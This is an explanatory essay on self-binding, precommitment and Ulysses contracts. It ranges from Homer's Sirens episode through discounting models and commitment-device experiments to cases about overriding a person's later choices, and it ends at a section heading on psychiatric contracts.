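# Self-binding and Ulysses contracts as reasons for entrenching commitments

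## The story of Ulysses and the argument drawn from it

Self-binding, which economists and philosophers also call precommitment, means acting now to remove, delay or penalise an option that one expects to choose wrongly later. A woman who gives away her car keys before her first drink binds herself. According to many political writers, a people also binds itself when it adopts a constitution that later majorities cannot easily amend. The usual illustration is Ulysses (the Latin name of the Greek hero Odysseus), who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the song of the Sirens and live. The theory built on that story is about when the fact that people once chose a restriction justifies holding them to it later, over their own protest.

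### The episode in the *Odyssey*

The story is in Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*, which A. T. Murray translated into English prose in 1919. On his way home from the Trojan War, Ulysses stops at the island of the goddess Circe, who warns him of the dangers ahead. The first is the Sirens. They sit in a meadow beside a great heap of human bones, and a man who comes near them "in ignorance" and hears them sing never gets home to his wife and children. Homer does not say how the victims die, as Gerald R. Lucas notes in *The Sirens* (2021), an annotated extract from Robert Fagles's translation.

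Circe advises Ulysses to stop his crew's ears with softened wax and have them row past the Sirens. He may listen if he wants to, but the men must first bind his hands and feet and tie him upright to the mast. If he begs them to let him go, they must add more rope.

He repeats all this to the crew with one change, which Lucas also notices. He says that Circe ordered him to listen, when she had only allowed it. Near the island the wind drops. Ulysses cuts up a cake of wax, kneads it soft in the sun and stops each man's ears. The men then tie him up and start rowing. The Sirens call to him by name. They offer him knowledge of everything the Greeks and Trojans suffered at Troy and of all that happens on earth, and claim that every sailor who hears them goes away wiser. Ulysses longs to hear more and signals with his brows for the men to untie him. They keep rowing, and two of them, Perimedes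 and Eurylochus, get up and pull the ropes tighter. Once the ship has passed the island and the song has faded, the men take out the wax and untie him.

The next danger on the voyage is Scylla, a six-headed monster whom no man can fight. Circe had told Ulysses not to arm himself against her and to row past as fast as possible. He forgets the instruction not to arm himself, puts on his armour and stands on the foredeck with two spears. He followed Circe's advice about the Sirens when his crew held him to it, but failed to follow her advice about Scylla when he had only his memory to rely on.

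### The vocabulary

Precommitment is the general term for what Ulysses did, and most examples of it are more ordinary than his. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz wrote that he chose to receive his academic salary in twelve monthly installments, although taking it in nine would have earned him interest.

A *Ulysses contract* is narrower because it needs other people. A person authorises them to hold her to a present decision even if she later objects. The drinker makes one if she gives her keys to a friend and tells him not to return them that night, whatever she says. A *commitment device* is whatever makes a precommitment hold, whether a rope, a law, a penalty, a delegate or a machine. Strotz mentions the Christmas Club, a savings scheme that keeps a person's money out of reach until the holidays. It pays so little interest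 that it is hard to explain except as a guard against spending.

*Entrenchment* means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, or impossible to change. A sports club does this if it lets a simple majority of members raise the fees but requires three quarters of them to agree before it sells the ground.

A *lapse* is a period in which an agent chooses something it rejects both before and afterward. Strotz used the word for the splurges and binges of people who otherwise plan sensibly. Someone lapses if she swears in the evening not to overeat, empties the fridge at midnight, and regrets it in the morning. Someone who gives up a diet and never regrets it has changed her mind instead. Lapses result from weakness, panic, or capture, which is control of a decision-maker by a person, faction or AI system with different aims.

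### From Seneca to Elster

People bound themselves in this way before anyone had a theory of it. In *On Anger*, Seneca described Romans who could not hold their wine and told their servants to take them away from the party, and others who knew that sickness made them unreasonable and ordered that nobody obey them when they were ill. Spinoza applied the idea to politics in the *Political Treatise*, published posthumously in 1677. He wrote that kings commonly follow the example of Ulysses by telling their judges to do justice without regard to persons, and to refuse even the king if he commands something against established law. On Spinoza's account, a judge who refuses still obeys the king, because the fundamental laws are the king's own lasting decrees and a passing wish of his is not yet law. Spinoza's Ulysses also threatens the crew and afterwards thanks them for ignoring him, though neither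 detail is in Homer. The thanks are a convenient addition because they show that Ulysses later approved, which is what a defender of the crew would most want to establish.

Systematic theory began in the mid-1950s with two economists who worked on different problems. Strotz, who began his article with Ulysses's orders to his crew, studied a consumer who chooses the best plan today but prefers a different one tomorrow, although he has learned nothing new. Such a person may commit himself irrevocably to the original plan or arrange a penalty for abandoning it. The economist Alfred Marshall, for example, had already remarked that the poor often bought coal or alcohol in small, expensive amounts so as not to keep a stock at home. But George Ainslie's *"Eyes Open" Self Control* credits Strotz with first explaining the need for such devices by the way people discount the future.

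Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) considers binding oneself to influence an adversary. It imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the bet to the seller. The seller can now take $16,000 or nothing. Unlike Ulysses, the buyer does not expect his own judgment to lapse. He gives up freedom in order to change what someone else does, which works only if the other side can see that he has done so. Schelling later turned to people's struggles with themselves, as he recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), but the two uses of binding are easy to confuse, and a good reason for one need not be a reason for the other. For example, a state that binds itself to influence a rival has not shown that its later judgment will be worse than its present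 one.

The social theorist Jon Elster made the Homeric scene the model for self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) and extended it to central banks and constitutions. By the time he returned to it in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he had come to doubt part of the political extension. The opening chapter, *Ulysses Revisited*, gives a longer list of what people protect themselves against: passion, a change in their preferences, and two varieties of time inconsistency, the shift of preference that Strotz described. Elster's list of methods is longer too. People remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay access to it, or keep themselves from knowing that it exists. Ulysses used two of these methods, since the ropes took an option away from him and the wax kept the rowers from hearing the Sirens.

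### The argument in six premises

The list below states what must hold if the example of Ulysses is to justify a binding. It is a reconstruction from three writers: Elster; the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who critically examined the political use of the idea in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998); and the philosopher János Kis, who later reopened the question, arguing against Waldron.

1. Foresight: the agent can predict the lapse.
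2. Authority: the agent's present judgment deserves to prevail over the judgment it will make during the lapse.
3. Identity: whoever imposes the binding also bears it.
4. Execution: someone carries out the instruction, and does no more than that.
5. Release: the binding ends when the lapse does.
6. Proportion: the harm avoided exceeds the flexibility lost, and no milder means would do.

A rule that fails one of these may still be good, but its defenders then need a different argument for it, such as that it is just or that it produces better decisions than the alternatives.

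Ulysses meets all six, though some more clearly than others. His foresight is unusually good. He has never heard the Sirens, and those who have are dead, so he cannot learn of his weakness from his own experience or theirs. But a goddess has told him where the danger lies, what causes it and how it will affect him. Few people who bind themselves know so much. The drinker, for example, knows only that she has wanted to drive home on most such evenings.

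It is harder to explain why Ulysses's earlier order should have authority over his later one. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that takes its title from Elster and is based on a lecture given at Oxford in 2025, Krzysztof Pelc asks his students how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. The man at the mast is still their captain, and he could claim to be better informed, since he has heard the song and they have not. But Circe foretold that he would plead to be released. She said the song beguiles whoever hears it, so his wish to stay is the symptom she predicted and gives the crew no new evidence about whether staying is safe. The bones in the meadow are evidence of the danger, and they support the earlier order. Kis calls this difference between the two states of mind a cognitive asymmetry, meaning that the same agent judges well at one time and badly at another. When the agent is clear-headed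 both times, the premise that the earlier order has authority needs some other support.

The ropes seem to raise no question of identity, because the man who gives the order is the man who is tied up. But Ulysses also decided that the rowers would not hear the song, told them that this was Circe's instruction, and stopped their ears with wax himself. They may have been glad of it, but Homer does not say that he asked them. The self-binding argument therefore covers only the ropes, and the wax needs the ordinary justification for protecting other people from danger. Rothwell's dissertation *Ulysses Rebound* (2025) disputes that identity matters so much, arguing that both sides of the constitutional debate wrongly assume that a real commitment must be self-imposed.

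The crew are close to ideal executors. The wax protects them from temptation and also keeps them from hearing Ulysses argue, which is presumably why he has to plead with his eyebrows. Their own lives depend on rowing past. In Schelling's example of a weaker arrangement, the seller can undo the commitment by offering the third party who holds the bet a small sum to let the buyer off. Nobody on the ship has anything to gain from such a deal. The premise also forbids executors to go beyond their instructions. With their captain helpless, the crew could have changed course or taken the ship, but they tightened the knots, as he had told them to, and kept rowing.

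The crew release Ulysses once the ship is clear of the island and out of range of the song. Homer does not explain how men with wax in their ears judged the moment, but they could see where the ship was. A release condition based on the ship's position has the merit that the crew can check it without asking Ulysses whether he has recovered. He is also bound for only one short passage, and the men free him as soon as it is over.

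Tying Ulysses to the mast was proportionate in that it saved him from death and took away little flexibility, since others were rowing and he had no decision to make while the song lasted. Whether milder means would have been enough depends on whether he was entitled to want to hear the song. He could have stopped his own ears, which would have been safer and required no rope, but he would have missed the song. He wished to hear it, and the Dickinson College Commentaries observe that Circe's plan let him do so without penalty. If his curiosity counts for something, the ropes were the least restrictive way to satisfy it and survive. A bare resolution to resist would have been milder, but his behaviour in front of Scylla shows that he could not be relied on to keep one. Strotz thought that people bind themselves less often than one might expect because they are unsure of their future tastes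 and opportunities and will give something up to keep their options open. Ulysses had almost no options to lose by being tied, so his is an easy case.

### From one man to a civilization

Ulysses relied on his crew and Seneca's drinkers on their servants to enforce their restrictions, but a people that wants to bind itself has to find enforcers among its own members. Its membership also changes, so those who vote for a restriction soon live beside others who never did. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), Stephen Holmes asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over the living, a question constitutional theorists have debated for decades.

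Advanced AI has led some writers to ask whether civilization as a whole should bind itself in advance, as Ulysses did, for two reasons. First, the temptations may be strong. A government or company that sincerely favours caution today may think differently with a rival close behind it, or with great wealth or power within reach. People may also hand decisions to AI systems for convenience and find later that they cannot easily take them back. These risks are a reason to make some commitments early. Second, AI may make rules last far longer than before, if AI systems can go on applying them after the people who wrote them are gone. A good restriction might then survive the moment of temptation, but a mistaken one might also survive and lead to lock-in, a state in which values or institutions are fixed for a very long time and are hard or impossible to reverse.

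## Why a rational person would remove their own options

A diner choosing from five dishes can still order whatever she would have ordered from any three of them, so extra options should never hurt a rational chooser. More generally, if the set T contains every option in the set S, the best option in T is at least as good as the best option in S. This fits most of life. Elster remarks in *Ulysses Revisited* that most people would rather have more money, more jobs to choose from and a wider range of possible spouses. By this reasoning, Ulysses could have done just as well without the ropes.

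The argument that extra options can't hurt holds only if a person ranks her options the same way when she chooses as when she decided which to keep, and if nobody else acts differently because she has them. Ulysses would rank his options differently within earshot of the Sirens than he did on Circe's island. Schelling's house buyer keeps the same preferences throughout, but his side bet changes what the seller will accept.

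### What counts as binding oneself

In 1979 Elster gave no one-sentence definition of self-binding. He set out five conditions, which Rothwell examines in *Ulysses Rebound*:

1. A person carries out one decision now in order to make it more likely that she will carry out another later.
2. If her act changes the options she will have later, the new set does not include the whole of the old one.
3. The act sets up a causal process in the outside world.
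4. The act meets less resistance in her than the later decision would have met without it.
5. The act is something she does, as opposed to something she fails to do.

A smoker who forgets her cigarettes at home may get through the afternoon without one, but she has not bound herself, because she did not leave them there to keep herself from smoking. The condition about options separates self-binding from ordinary saving, in which a person gives up something now to have more choices later. The condition about resistance excludes remedies that are as hard to carry out as the change they are meant to bring about. A smoker who plans to build up her willpower at the gym gains nothing if going to the gym takes as much willpower as quitting.

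The most important condition is that self-binding must set up a causal process in the outside world. Elster used it to exclude bare resolutions, which he called "decisions to decide". Someone who has broken the same resolution many times has good evidence that she will break it again, so she should rely on some structure outside herself to hold her to it. Waldron objected that this condition fits even the standard examples badly. A friend who holds a drinker's car keys is not a mechanism, because the arrangement works only through the friend's judgment on the night. If the drinker's child falls ill at midnight, the friend has to decide what the instruction now requires. Rothwell replies that the drinker's loss of control is the purpose of the arrangement. Elster came to think that the condition raises a different difficulty for a whole society, which has almost nothing outside itself that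 could bind it.

An outside structure can help even if it leaves the unwanted act possible. Elster's examples from 1979 include going for a long walk in the mountains, where there are no cigarettes, and telling one's friends that one has stopped smoking. After telling her friends, the smoker can still smoke, but she will face sarcastic comments if she does. Elster thought that changing the rewards in this way, while also trying to change the desire itself, was the most useful approach in everyday life, because the drawbacks of making an act physically impossible usually outweigh the benefits. Rothwell complains that Elster and his critics later forgot this and judged constitutions as if they had to make unwanted acts impossible, as the mountain walk does.

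By 2000 Elster had separated the reasons for binding from the devices, and each device suits some reasons better than others. Delay works well against passion. A man who wants to resign in a rage may need only a rule that he wait a day. The same rule does nothing for a man who expects his values to drift over twenty years. He would have to remove the option or attach a penalty to it. Ignorance works where knowing about the temptation triggers the desire, as with a dieter who does not know there is cake in the house. Elster's remaining reason, time inconsistency, has two varieties. One comes from the way people discount the future, as in Strotz's account. The other comes from their dealings with each other and can affect someone whose preferences never change.

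### How discounting can reverse a choice

To discount a reward is to value it less because it is delayed. Banks and investors discount exponentially. If δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1, a reward A that is t days away is worth

A × δ^t

With a daily discount factor δ of 0.9, each extra day of waiting reduces a reward's present value by a tenth. The ratio between the present values of two rewards therefore stays the same as they get closer, and a person who prefers the larger, later reward a month ahead will still prefer it on the day the smaller one becomes available.

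A hyperbolic discounter values the same reward at

A ÷ (1 + kt)

where k measures impatience. This curve drops steeply over the first few days and then flattens, so a short delay matters a great deal when the reward is close and hardly at all when it is far off. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, who spent decades on the subject, writes that experiments on animals and people have repeatedly found that hyperbolic curves describe spontaneous choice better than exponential ones. Ainslie (2003), in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, adds that the same experiments found subjects choosing committing devices early, before the tempting reward came close.

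Economists mostly use a simpler formula with a similar effect, called beta-delta or quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The economist David Laibson, who brought it into wide use, also calls it present bias. In the notation of a lecture by Laibson (2018), with u for the satisfaction of each period, a person at time t maximises

U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …)

The delta terms discount exponentially. When beta is below 1, it further reduces the value of everything that is not immediate, by the same proportion whatever the delay. Today, this reduction applies to outcomes both tomorrow and the day after, so it does not affect the choice between them. Tomorrow, it will apply only to the later outcome.

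Suppose a person can have 60 units of satisfaction tomorrow or 100 the day after. The table shows what each option is worth to her under the three formulas. For simplicity, the beta-delta formula uses β = 0.5 and δ = 1.

| Discounting | Valued today | Valued tomorrow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 54 and 81 | 60 and 90 | She waits, as planned |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 30 and 33.3 | 60 and 50 | She plans to wait, then takes the 60 |
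| Beta-delta, β = 0.5, δ = 1 | 30 and 50 | 60 and 50 | She plans to wait, then takes the 60 |

In the beta-delta case, she would like to wait, because today she values the later reward at 50 and the early one at 30. If she leaves the choice open, she will take the early reward tomorrow, when it will be worth 60 to her and the later one only 50. She would therefore pay up to 20 today for a device that removed the early option, since by today's values she would get 50 with the device and will get 30 without it.

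She would pay it only if she saw the reversal coming. Economists call a person sophisticated if she knows her own beta and naive if she believes it is 1. A naive person expects to wait tomorrow, so she sees no use for a device. Someone partly naive may know that she is impatient but underestimate how impatient she is. In this example, anyone who believes her beta is above 0.6 predicts that she will hold out, so she doesn't buy the device.

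A rival explanation keeps the exponential curve and adds a sudden surge of appetite when the tempting thing comes near. Ainslie doubts that this can explain most lapses. Cues precede nearly every reward, so a person who had often felt the surge would learn to expect it and would value the reward accordingly from the start. Addicts also often take precautions against the surge, which they would not do if it always surprised them. He allows that sudden overwhelming appetites are common and need their own explanation, so his argument leaves room for Elster's passion as a separate reason for binding.

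### When flexibility is worth more than commitment

The example so far leaves out unexpected events, which makes binding look better than it usually is. Suppose that with probability q the early option turns out tomorrow to be worth 200 for a good reason, such as needing the money she meant to leave alone for urgent medical treatment. Today she values that outcome at 100, twice the 50 she gets from waiting, so she would want her later self to take it.

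If she binds herself she gets 50 whatever happens. If she does not, she takes the early option in either case, and gets 30 with probability 1 − q and 100 with probability q. Binding gains her 20 when the temptation is an ordinary one and costs her 50 when the need is real, so it pays only if

20(1 − q) > 50q

or 20 > 70q, which means that q must be below 2/7, about 29 per cent. At a probability of one in ten, binding is still worth 13. At three in ten it has become a small loss, although her weakness is exactly as bad as before.

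She would do better with a contract that released her only in the emergency. If an outsider could check the medical bill, she would keep the whole gain and risk nothing. But if nobody else can tell whether the need is real, the exception is useless, because tomorrow she will claim it either way.

A fine can help where a prohibition is too rigid. If she must pay 20 for taking the early reward, she leaves the ordinary 60 alone, since 40 is less than 50, but still takes the 200 and pays. The fine costs her only 10 in today's terms when the emergency comes, and it is worth having as long as q is below 2/3. But it has to be the right size. With a fine of 5, giving in still leaves her 55, which is more than 50, so she gives in and loses the 5 as well.

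Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out the general form of this trade-off for a person dividing her money between consumption now and saving for later. Before the period begins, she values the division at θU(c) + W(k), where c is what she consumes now, k is what she keeps, and θ (theta) measures how much she needs the money now. When she comes to choose, she values it at θU(c) + βW(k). Only the weight she gives the future, β (beta), has changed. Nobody else can observe θ. If others could, Amador and colleagues point out, she could sign a contract that depended on it and avoid the temptation altogether.

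How much choice she should keep depends on how strong the temptation is compared with how much her needs vary. If she has two possible needs, one low and one high, and temptation is weak enough, she can offer herself the ideal amount for each and trust herself to pick honestly. If temptation is stronger, she should still allow herself two amounts, but she has to make the larger one more generous than is ideal. Once β is no greater than the low need divided by the high one, she should allow herself no choice and consume the same amount in both cases. With a β of 0.5, for example, choice is worth keeping only if the high need makes present consumption more than twice as valuable as the low need does.

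When needs vary continuously, the best arrangement always gives the same amount to everyone whose need exceeds some threshold, as a minimum-savings rule does. Amador and colleagues explain that people who claim the greatest need would, if left free, consume more than their earlier selves would have approved for any level of need, so giving them flexibility has no benefit. Under further conditions on how needs are distributed, the best arrangement is simply a minimum level of savings, above which a person may choose freely. The same mathematics applies to a government that values public spending more than its citizens do, except that the minimum becomes a spending cap. Both rules restrict only the choices where abuse is most likely.

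### Commitments aimed at other people

The second of Elster's two kinds of time inconsistency can arise without discounting or weakness of will. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the standard account in *Rules Rather Than Discretion* (1977), with a flood plain as one of their examples. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, and announces that it will not pay for dams to protect them. But once the houses stand, its best option is to protect them. Builders foresee this and build anyway. The government ends up with the houses and the bill for the dams, even though its judgment was sound at every stage and its aims never changed. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this.

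The government in this story resembles Schelling's house buyer more than Ulysses, since its law would work by changing what other people do. Ulysses has no reason to be tied to the mast if he will be thinking clearly there. The flood-plain law would be justified even if everyone thought clearly throughout, but not if the builders didn't believe it or never heard of it. A defender of a strategic commitment therefore doesn't need to claim that later decision-makers will be weak or irrational, and evidence that people sometimes are doesn't support the defense. Many arguments for binding governments mix the two justifications. For example, the familiar argument for central banks that politicians cannot direct is partly that politicians will give in to temptation before an election, and partly that firms and unions will set lower prices and wages if they trust the bank. Either claim may be true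 without the other.

### Whether a resolution can bind without ropes

Elster requires an outside mechanism because he has a low opinion of resolutions. The philosopher Bruno Verbeek disagrees. In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) imagines Ulysses as an office worker in Troy who has to pass a bar called the Sirens on his way home to Penelope for dinner. He prefers to go home now, but he knows that when his friends call to him he will prefer to join them, and that he will be perfectly rational when he does. On Elster's view, he should take a different road. Verbeek thinks he can decide to go home, wave to his friends and keep walking, and that his decision makes it rational to do so.

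His argument draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning. People have limited time and make mistakes under pressure, so they settle questions in advance. A plan would be useless for this if its maker kept reconsidering it, so a rational planner keeps to it unless something new comes to light. Ulysses has learned nothing new when he stands outside the bar, because he foresaw both the invitation and his desire to accept it. He also has some reason to distrust a judgment he forms at the door with his friends shouting, and so to rely on his earlier one.

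That last step limits what the argument can justify. Verbeek compares Ulysses with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls disgusting and has noticed that older boys do not. Like Ulysses, Mark can predict that his preferences will change, but he has no reason to think his judgment will be worse at sixteen, so he should make no resolution. A predicted change of mind is therefore a reason to commit, whether by resolution or by physical constraint, only if the person also has reason to think the later judgment will be less reliable.

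Critics of this account call it bootstrapping, because if merely deciding to do something creates a reason to do it, people could give themselves reasons for anything. Verbeek accepts that decisions sometimes do create reasons, and gives the example of a mother with one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides that Peter will get it if a coin lands heads and Jane if it lands tails. When it lands tails, fairness requires that Jane get the treat, though the mother could just as well have swapped the sides. The example works because nothing else favoured either child. It is less help with Ulysses at the door of the bar, because by then he thinks one of his options is better than the other. His case has to rest on the distrust of late judgments.

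Verbeek also thinks that a person who expects to be unable to act on his decision when the time comes should take causal measures, such as the ropes that held Homer's Ulysses. How many people are like Ulysses remains in dispute. Ainslie thinks that refusing to reopen a question works against brief urges such as panic but not against addictions, which force a person to keep reconsidering the choice for hours or days.

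His own account of willpower relies on grouping choices. If the woman in the earlier example sees tomorrow's decision as also settling an identical one next week, giving in is worth 60 plus a discounted 30, or 90, and holding out is worth 50 plus 50, or 100. She holds out without any device, provided she believes that her next choice will match this one. A single lapse can destroy that belief, and Ainslie warns that people who govern themselves this way tend to become compulsive. Taking another road home has no such side effects. In the terms of *Ulysses' will*, a game-theoretic study of the same question, the man who takes another road shows self-control but not willpower.

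### What happens when people are offered the ropes

The theory predicts that people who know their weakness will want commitment devices and benefit from them. In the best-known test, described in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 present and former clients, then offered a randomly chosen 710 of them an account that restricted access to their own savings, and 202 (28.4 per cent) accepted. After twelve months, average balances had grown by 81 percentage points more among the clients assigned to receive the offer than in the control group. That average includes clients who turned the account down, so the difference does not just reflect keen savers choosing the account.

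The evidence that the account attracted people with a present bias is weaker. Women were more likely to open it if their answers to hypothetical questions about money showed a present bias. There was no such link for men, or for women when the questions were about rice or ice cream.

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a harsher device on smokers in the same country. A smoker paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Smokers got their money back if they passed, and otherwise it went to charity. Only 11 per cent of the smokers who received the offer took it, but the group with the offer was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the difference was still there in a surprise test at twelve months. If the offer affected only those who accepted it, it made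 roughly a quarter of them quit.

Anett John's experiment with a regular savings plan, also in the Philippines, went less well. *When Commitment Fails* describes an account with fixed instalments and a default penalty that each client chose for herself. The offer raised average bank savings considerably, but 55 per cent of the clients who signed up defaulted. John's data fit the explanation that many had chosen penalties too small to keep them saving. Like the woman with a fine of 5, they gave in and also paid the penalty. People who foresee a lapse but underestimate the temptation can end up worse off than people who foresee nothing, because those who foresee nothing never sign up for a penalty.

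The most probing of these experiments casts doubt on what it means when people sign such contracts. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,248 members of a gym in a large Midwestern city. They asked each member to choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 payable only if they came at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. Nobody with consistent preferences has a reason to accept the condition, because it can only cost them money. Yet 64 per cent accepted it for 8 visits, 49 per cent for 12 and 32 per cent for 16. The condition also raised attendance, by an average of 3.51 visits among members randomly assigned to the 12-visit version.

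Carrera and colleagues then offered the reverse, $80 if the member came *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted that as well, and about half of those who had signed up to exercise more also signed up to exercise less. No one can be using both contracts to guard against the same weakness. Carrera and colleagues found that neither confusion between the two offers nor inattention explained the result. They think that many members misjudged what the contracts were worth to them, and that some people tend to accept any novel offer. When the experimenters told members about their past attendance, and that people at this gym usually overestimate how often they will come, demand for the contracts to exercise more fell.

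Carrera and colleagues estimate that the members were present-biased, with an average beta of 0.55, but believed their beta was 0.84 on average. Someone with those two numbers who faced the choice between 60 and 100 would take the 60, because she would value the delayed 100 at only 55. The day before, she would have predicted that she would wait, because she expected to value it at 84. A commitment device could help her more than anyone else in that example, but she sees no need for one. By the same estimates, members who took up the three contracts lost the equivalent of $7.91, $18.69 and $10.51 each, judged by their own long-run interests. A plain payment per visit, scaled to produce the same extra exercise, did far more good.

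A gym is a mild setting, and Carrera and colleagues do not claim that their result holds everywhere. They cite an experiment by Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan with data-entry workers, in which choosing a commitment contract was associated with signs of time inconsistency, but only after the workers had repeated experience with the contracts. Of the thirty-three studies of who takes up such contracts that existed by 2021, only seventeen mentioned that something other than self-control might explain the choice. Carrera and colleagues also show that even moderate uncertainty about the future should leave little demand for pure penalties, for the same reason that produced the 2/7 threshold, which would make the number of people who signed at the gym surprisingly high.

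## When an earlier decision may override a later one

People usually let a later decision replace an earlier one. A new will cancels the old one, and a patient who agreed to an operation on Monday can refuse it on Tuesday. So even if a woman correctly foresees a lapse and finds a device that works, she must still give her friends a reason to follow what she said before instead of what she is saying now, other than that she said it first.

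In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) describes a hotel guest who knows he will want to watch the late film. He can ask for a room with a television. If he would rather not watch, he can ask for a room without one, or even pay extra to have the set disconnected. When he asks for the television, he plans around his later preference, as people usually do, but when he avoids it, he tries to stop himself from acting on that preference.

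Three facts might entitle a person to override his own later decision in advance. He may be competent now, meaning that he can understand and weigh the decision, and incompetent later. His present choice may fit values he has held for years, while the later one conflicts with them. Or he may endorse the restriction both before and after the period when he rejects it. All three seem to hold for Ulysses, so we cannot tell from his story which of them matters. Cases where only some of them hold are more helpful.

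### People who beg for release

Schelling's main example comes from an early film of *Moby Dick*. A whale has taken Captain Ahab's leg, and three seamen hold him down while the ship's blacksmith approaches with a red-hot iron to cauterise the stump. Ahab begs them not to. He is conscious, speaks clearly and knows what an untreated wound will do. They cauterise it anyway, and he later shows no sign of resenting them for it.

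Most people side with the crew for holding Ahab down, but the reason cannot be that he is incompetent, because until the iron touches him he understands what is at stake as well as anyone on board. Schelling says he would want the crew to hold him down too, but notes that this is easy to say when nobody is about to burn him. The man facing an hour of agony may know better than a calm adviser whether it is worth enduring to save his life.

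Ahab's later gratitude, if he feels any, does not settle the matter either, because by then he has kept his life and no longer feels the pain. Schelling imagines telling him that the other leg is infected and needs the same treatment, and wonders whether Ahab would take back his thanks. Schelling tentatively concludes that he has no way of comparing the pain with the life. When he sides with the crew, he is siding with the Ahab who wants to live.

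Ahab also never asked anyone to hold him. Schelling describes a patient who does ask. He is allergic to anaesthetic and signs a statement, before witnesses, that the surgeons should carry on whatever he screams. The statement is valuable because it comes before the treatment. Approval that comes only afterwards may be a product of the treatment itself, just as a cult may make its converts grateful for their conversion. Approval given both before and after is harder to dismiss on those grounds. The patient can still complain that he signed without knowing what the pain would be like, though this complaint is weaker if he has had the operation before.

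Approval before and after doesn't help when two states of mind keep alternating, because each state comes both before and after the other. Schelling describes a patient who pleads at night for an end to an unbearable life, is relieved at midday that nobody took him seriously, and pleads again the next night. Perhaps the patient is in agony at night and forgets it by day, or perhaps the darkness distorts his judgment. Schelling suggests that both selves may be authentic, in which case the problem is how to deal fairly with two people who want opposite things. A doctor would have a reason to treat one plea as a symptom only if there were some evidence that the patient judges worse in one state than in the other.

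### A man who has changed his ideals

The philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case in which the later decision is not a lapse. A young socialist nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit large estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks for her consent. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel that she has obligations to two different people, and that her husband cannot release her from a promise she made to the young man.

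The older man changed his mind when he was not drunk, ill or in a hurry. He may know more about land and peasants than he did at twenty. His new values may last longer than the old ones did, and he will probably never regret them. The Ulysses argument therefore gives his wife no reason to hold him to what he used to think.

The argument still fails if we treat him as two people. If the husband is still the person who asked for the promise, he can release his wife from it. If he is someone else, the young man was trying to give away another person's inheritance, and the binding fails the premise of identity. His wife may have other reasons to refuse, such as thinking the gift is just or feeling loyal to the man she married. If he had promised the land to the peasants, they would also have a claim, because a person cannot cancel his own promise to someone else.

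### When the stricter self is the wrong one

The economist Tyler Cowen (1991), in *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation*, sees no general reason to favour a person's rule-oriented self over the impulsive self, although these examples may suggest one. He defines the rule-oriented self as the part of a personality that imposes regularity on behaviour, and the impulsive self as the part that favours spontaneity. The rule-oriented self can produce workaholics, compulsive exercisers and misers, and can ignore what the rest of the person gives up to follow its rules.

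Elster argued that the self who plans ahead is typically the one who wants to resist temptation, and proposed using this difference to identify the authentic self. Cowen replies that impulsive people also bind themselves. He cites the sociologist Robert Merton's study of a wartime radio appeal for Americans to buy bonds. Some listeners telephoned at once to commit themselves before their doubts returned. Like Ulysses, they foresaw a change of preference and blocked it, but the judgment they blocked was their more sober one. Schelling similarly worries that if the law enforced private vows, Mr Hyde might be the first to sign and oblige Dr Jekyll to keep the potion in the house.

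Immanuel Kant is Cowen's extreme example of a man whose rules were too strong. According to a biographer Cowen quotes, Kant regulated his meals, work and walks to the minute. He ordered his servant to wake him at five every morning and never let him sleep longer, however hard he pleaded. Kant boasted that in thirty years the servant had never had to call him twice.

This arrangement passes every test so far. Kant was alert when he gave the order and drowsy when it took effect, the order fitted his lifelong values, and he approved of it both before and after. If Cowen is right that the regime harmed him, that approval may show only that the same strict self was judging both times. Cowen admits that he relies more on argument and anecdote than on psychological research, and Kant might have answered that he liked his life. Schelling's example of anorexia is more troubling. A young woman may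 plan her fasting carefully, hold to it for years, and approve of it before and after every meal she regrets. If she asks a friend to keep food from her, the friend should refuse, because even her calm judgment about food is distorted.

An earlier decision therefore has authority only if the person was judging that matter well when she made it and is judging it badly now. Her lasting values help others work out what she would want, and her later approval is evidence that they read the situation correctly, but neither alone is enough to give the earlier decision authority. By this standard, the justification for the crew's treatment of Ahab depends on the good it did him, since he had given them no earlier order to obey and had not lost his reason.

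By the same standard, an observer can tell a lapse from a change of mind while it is happening. A friend holding a drinker's car keys cannot know what she will think in the morning, but he can tell whether she is drunk, whether she has behaved this way before, and whether she is doing what she said she would do. If she is sober and explains that her child is ill, her earlier instruction to keep the keys no longer applies.

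### How law handles a psychiatric Ulysses contract

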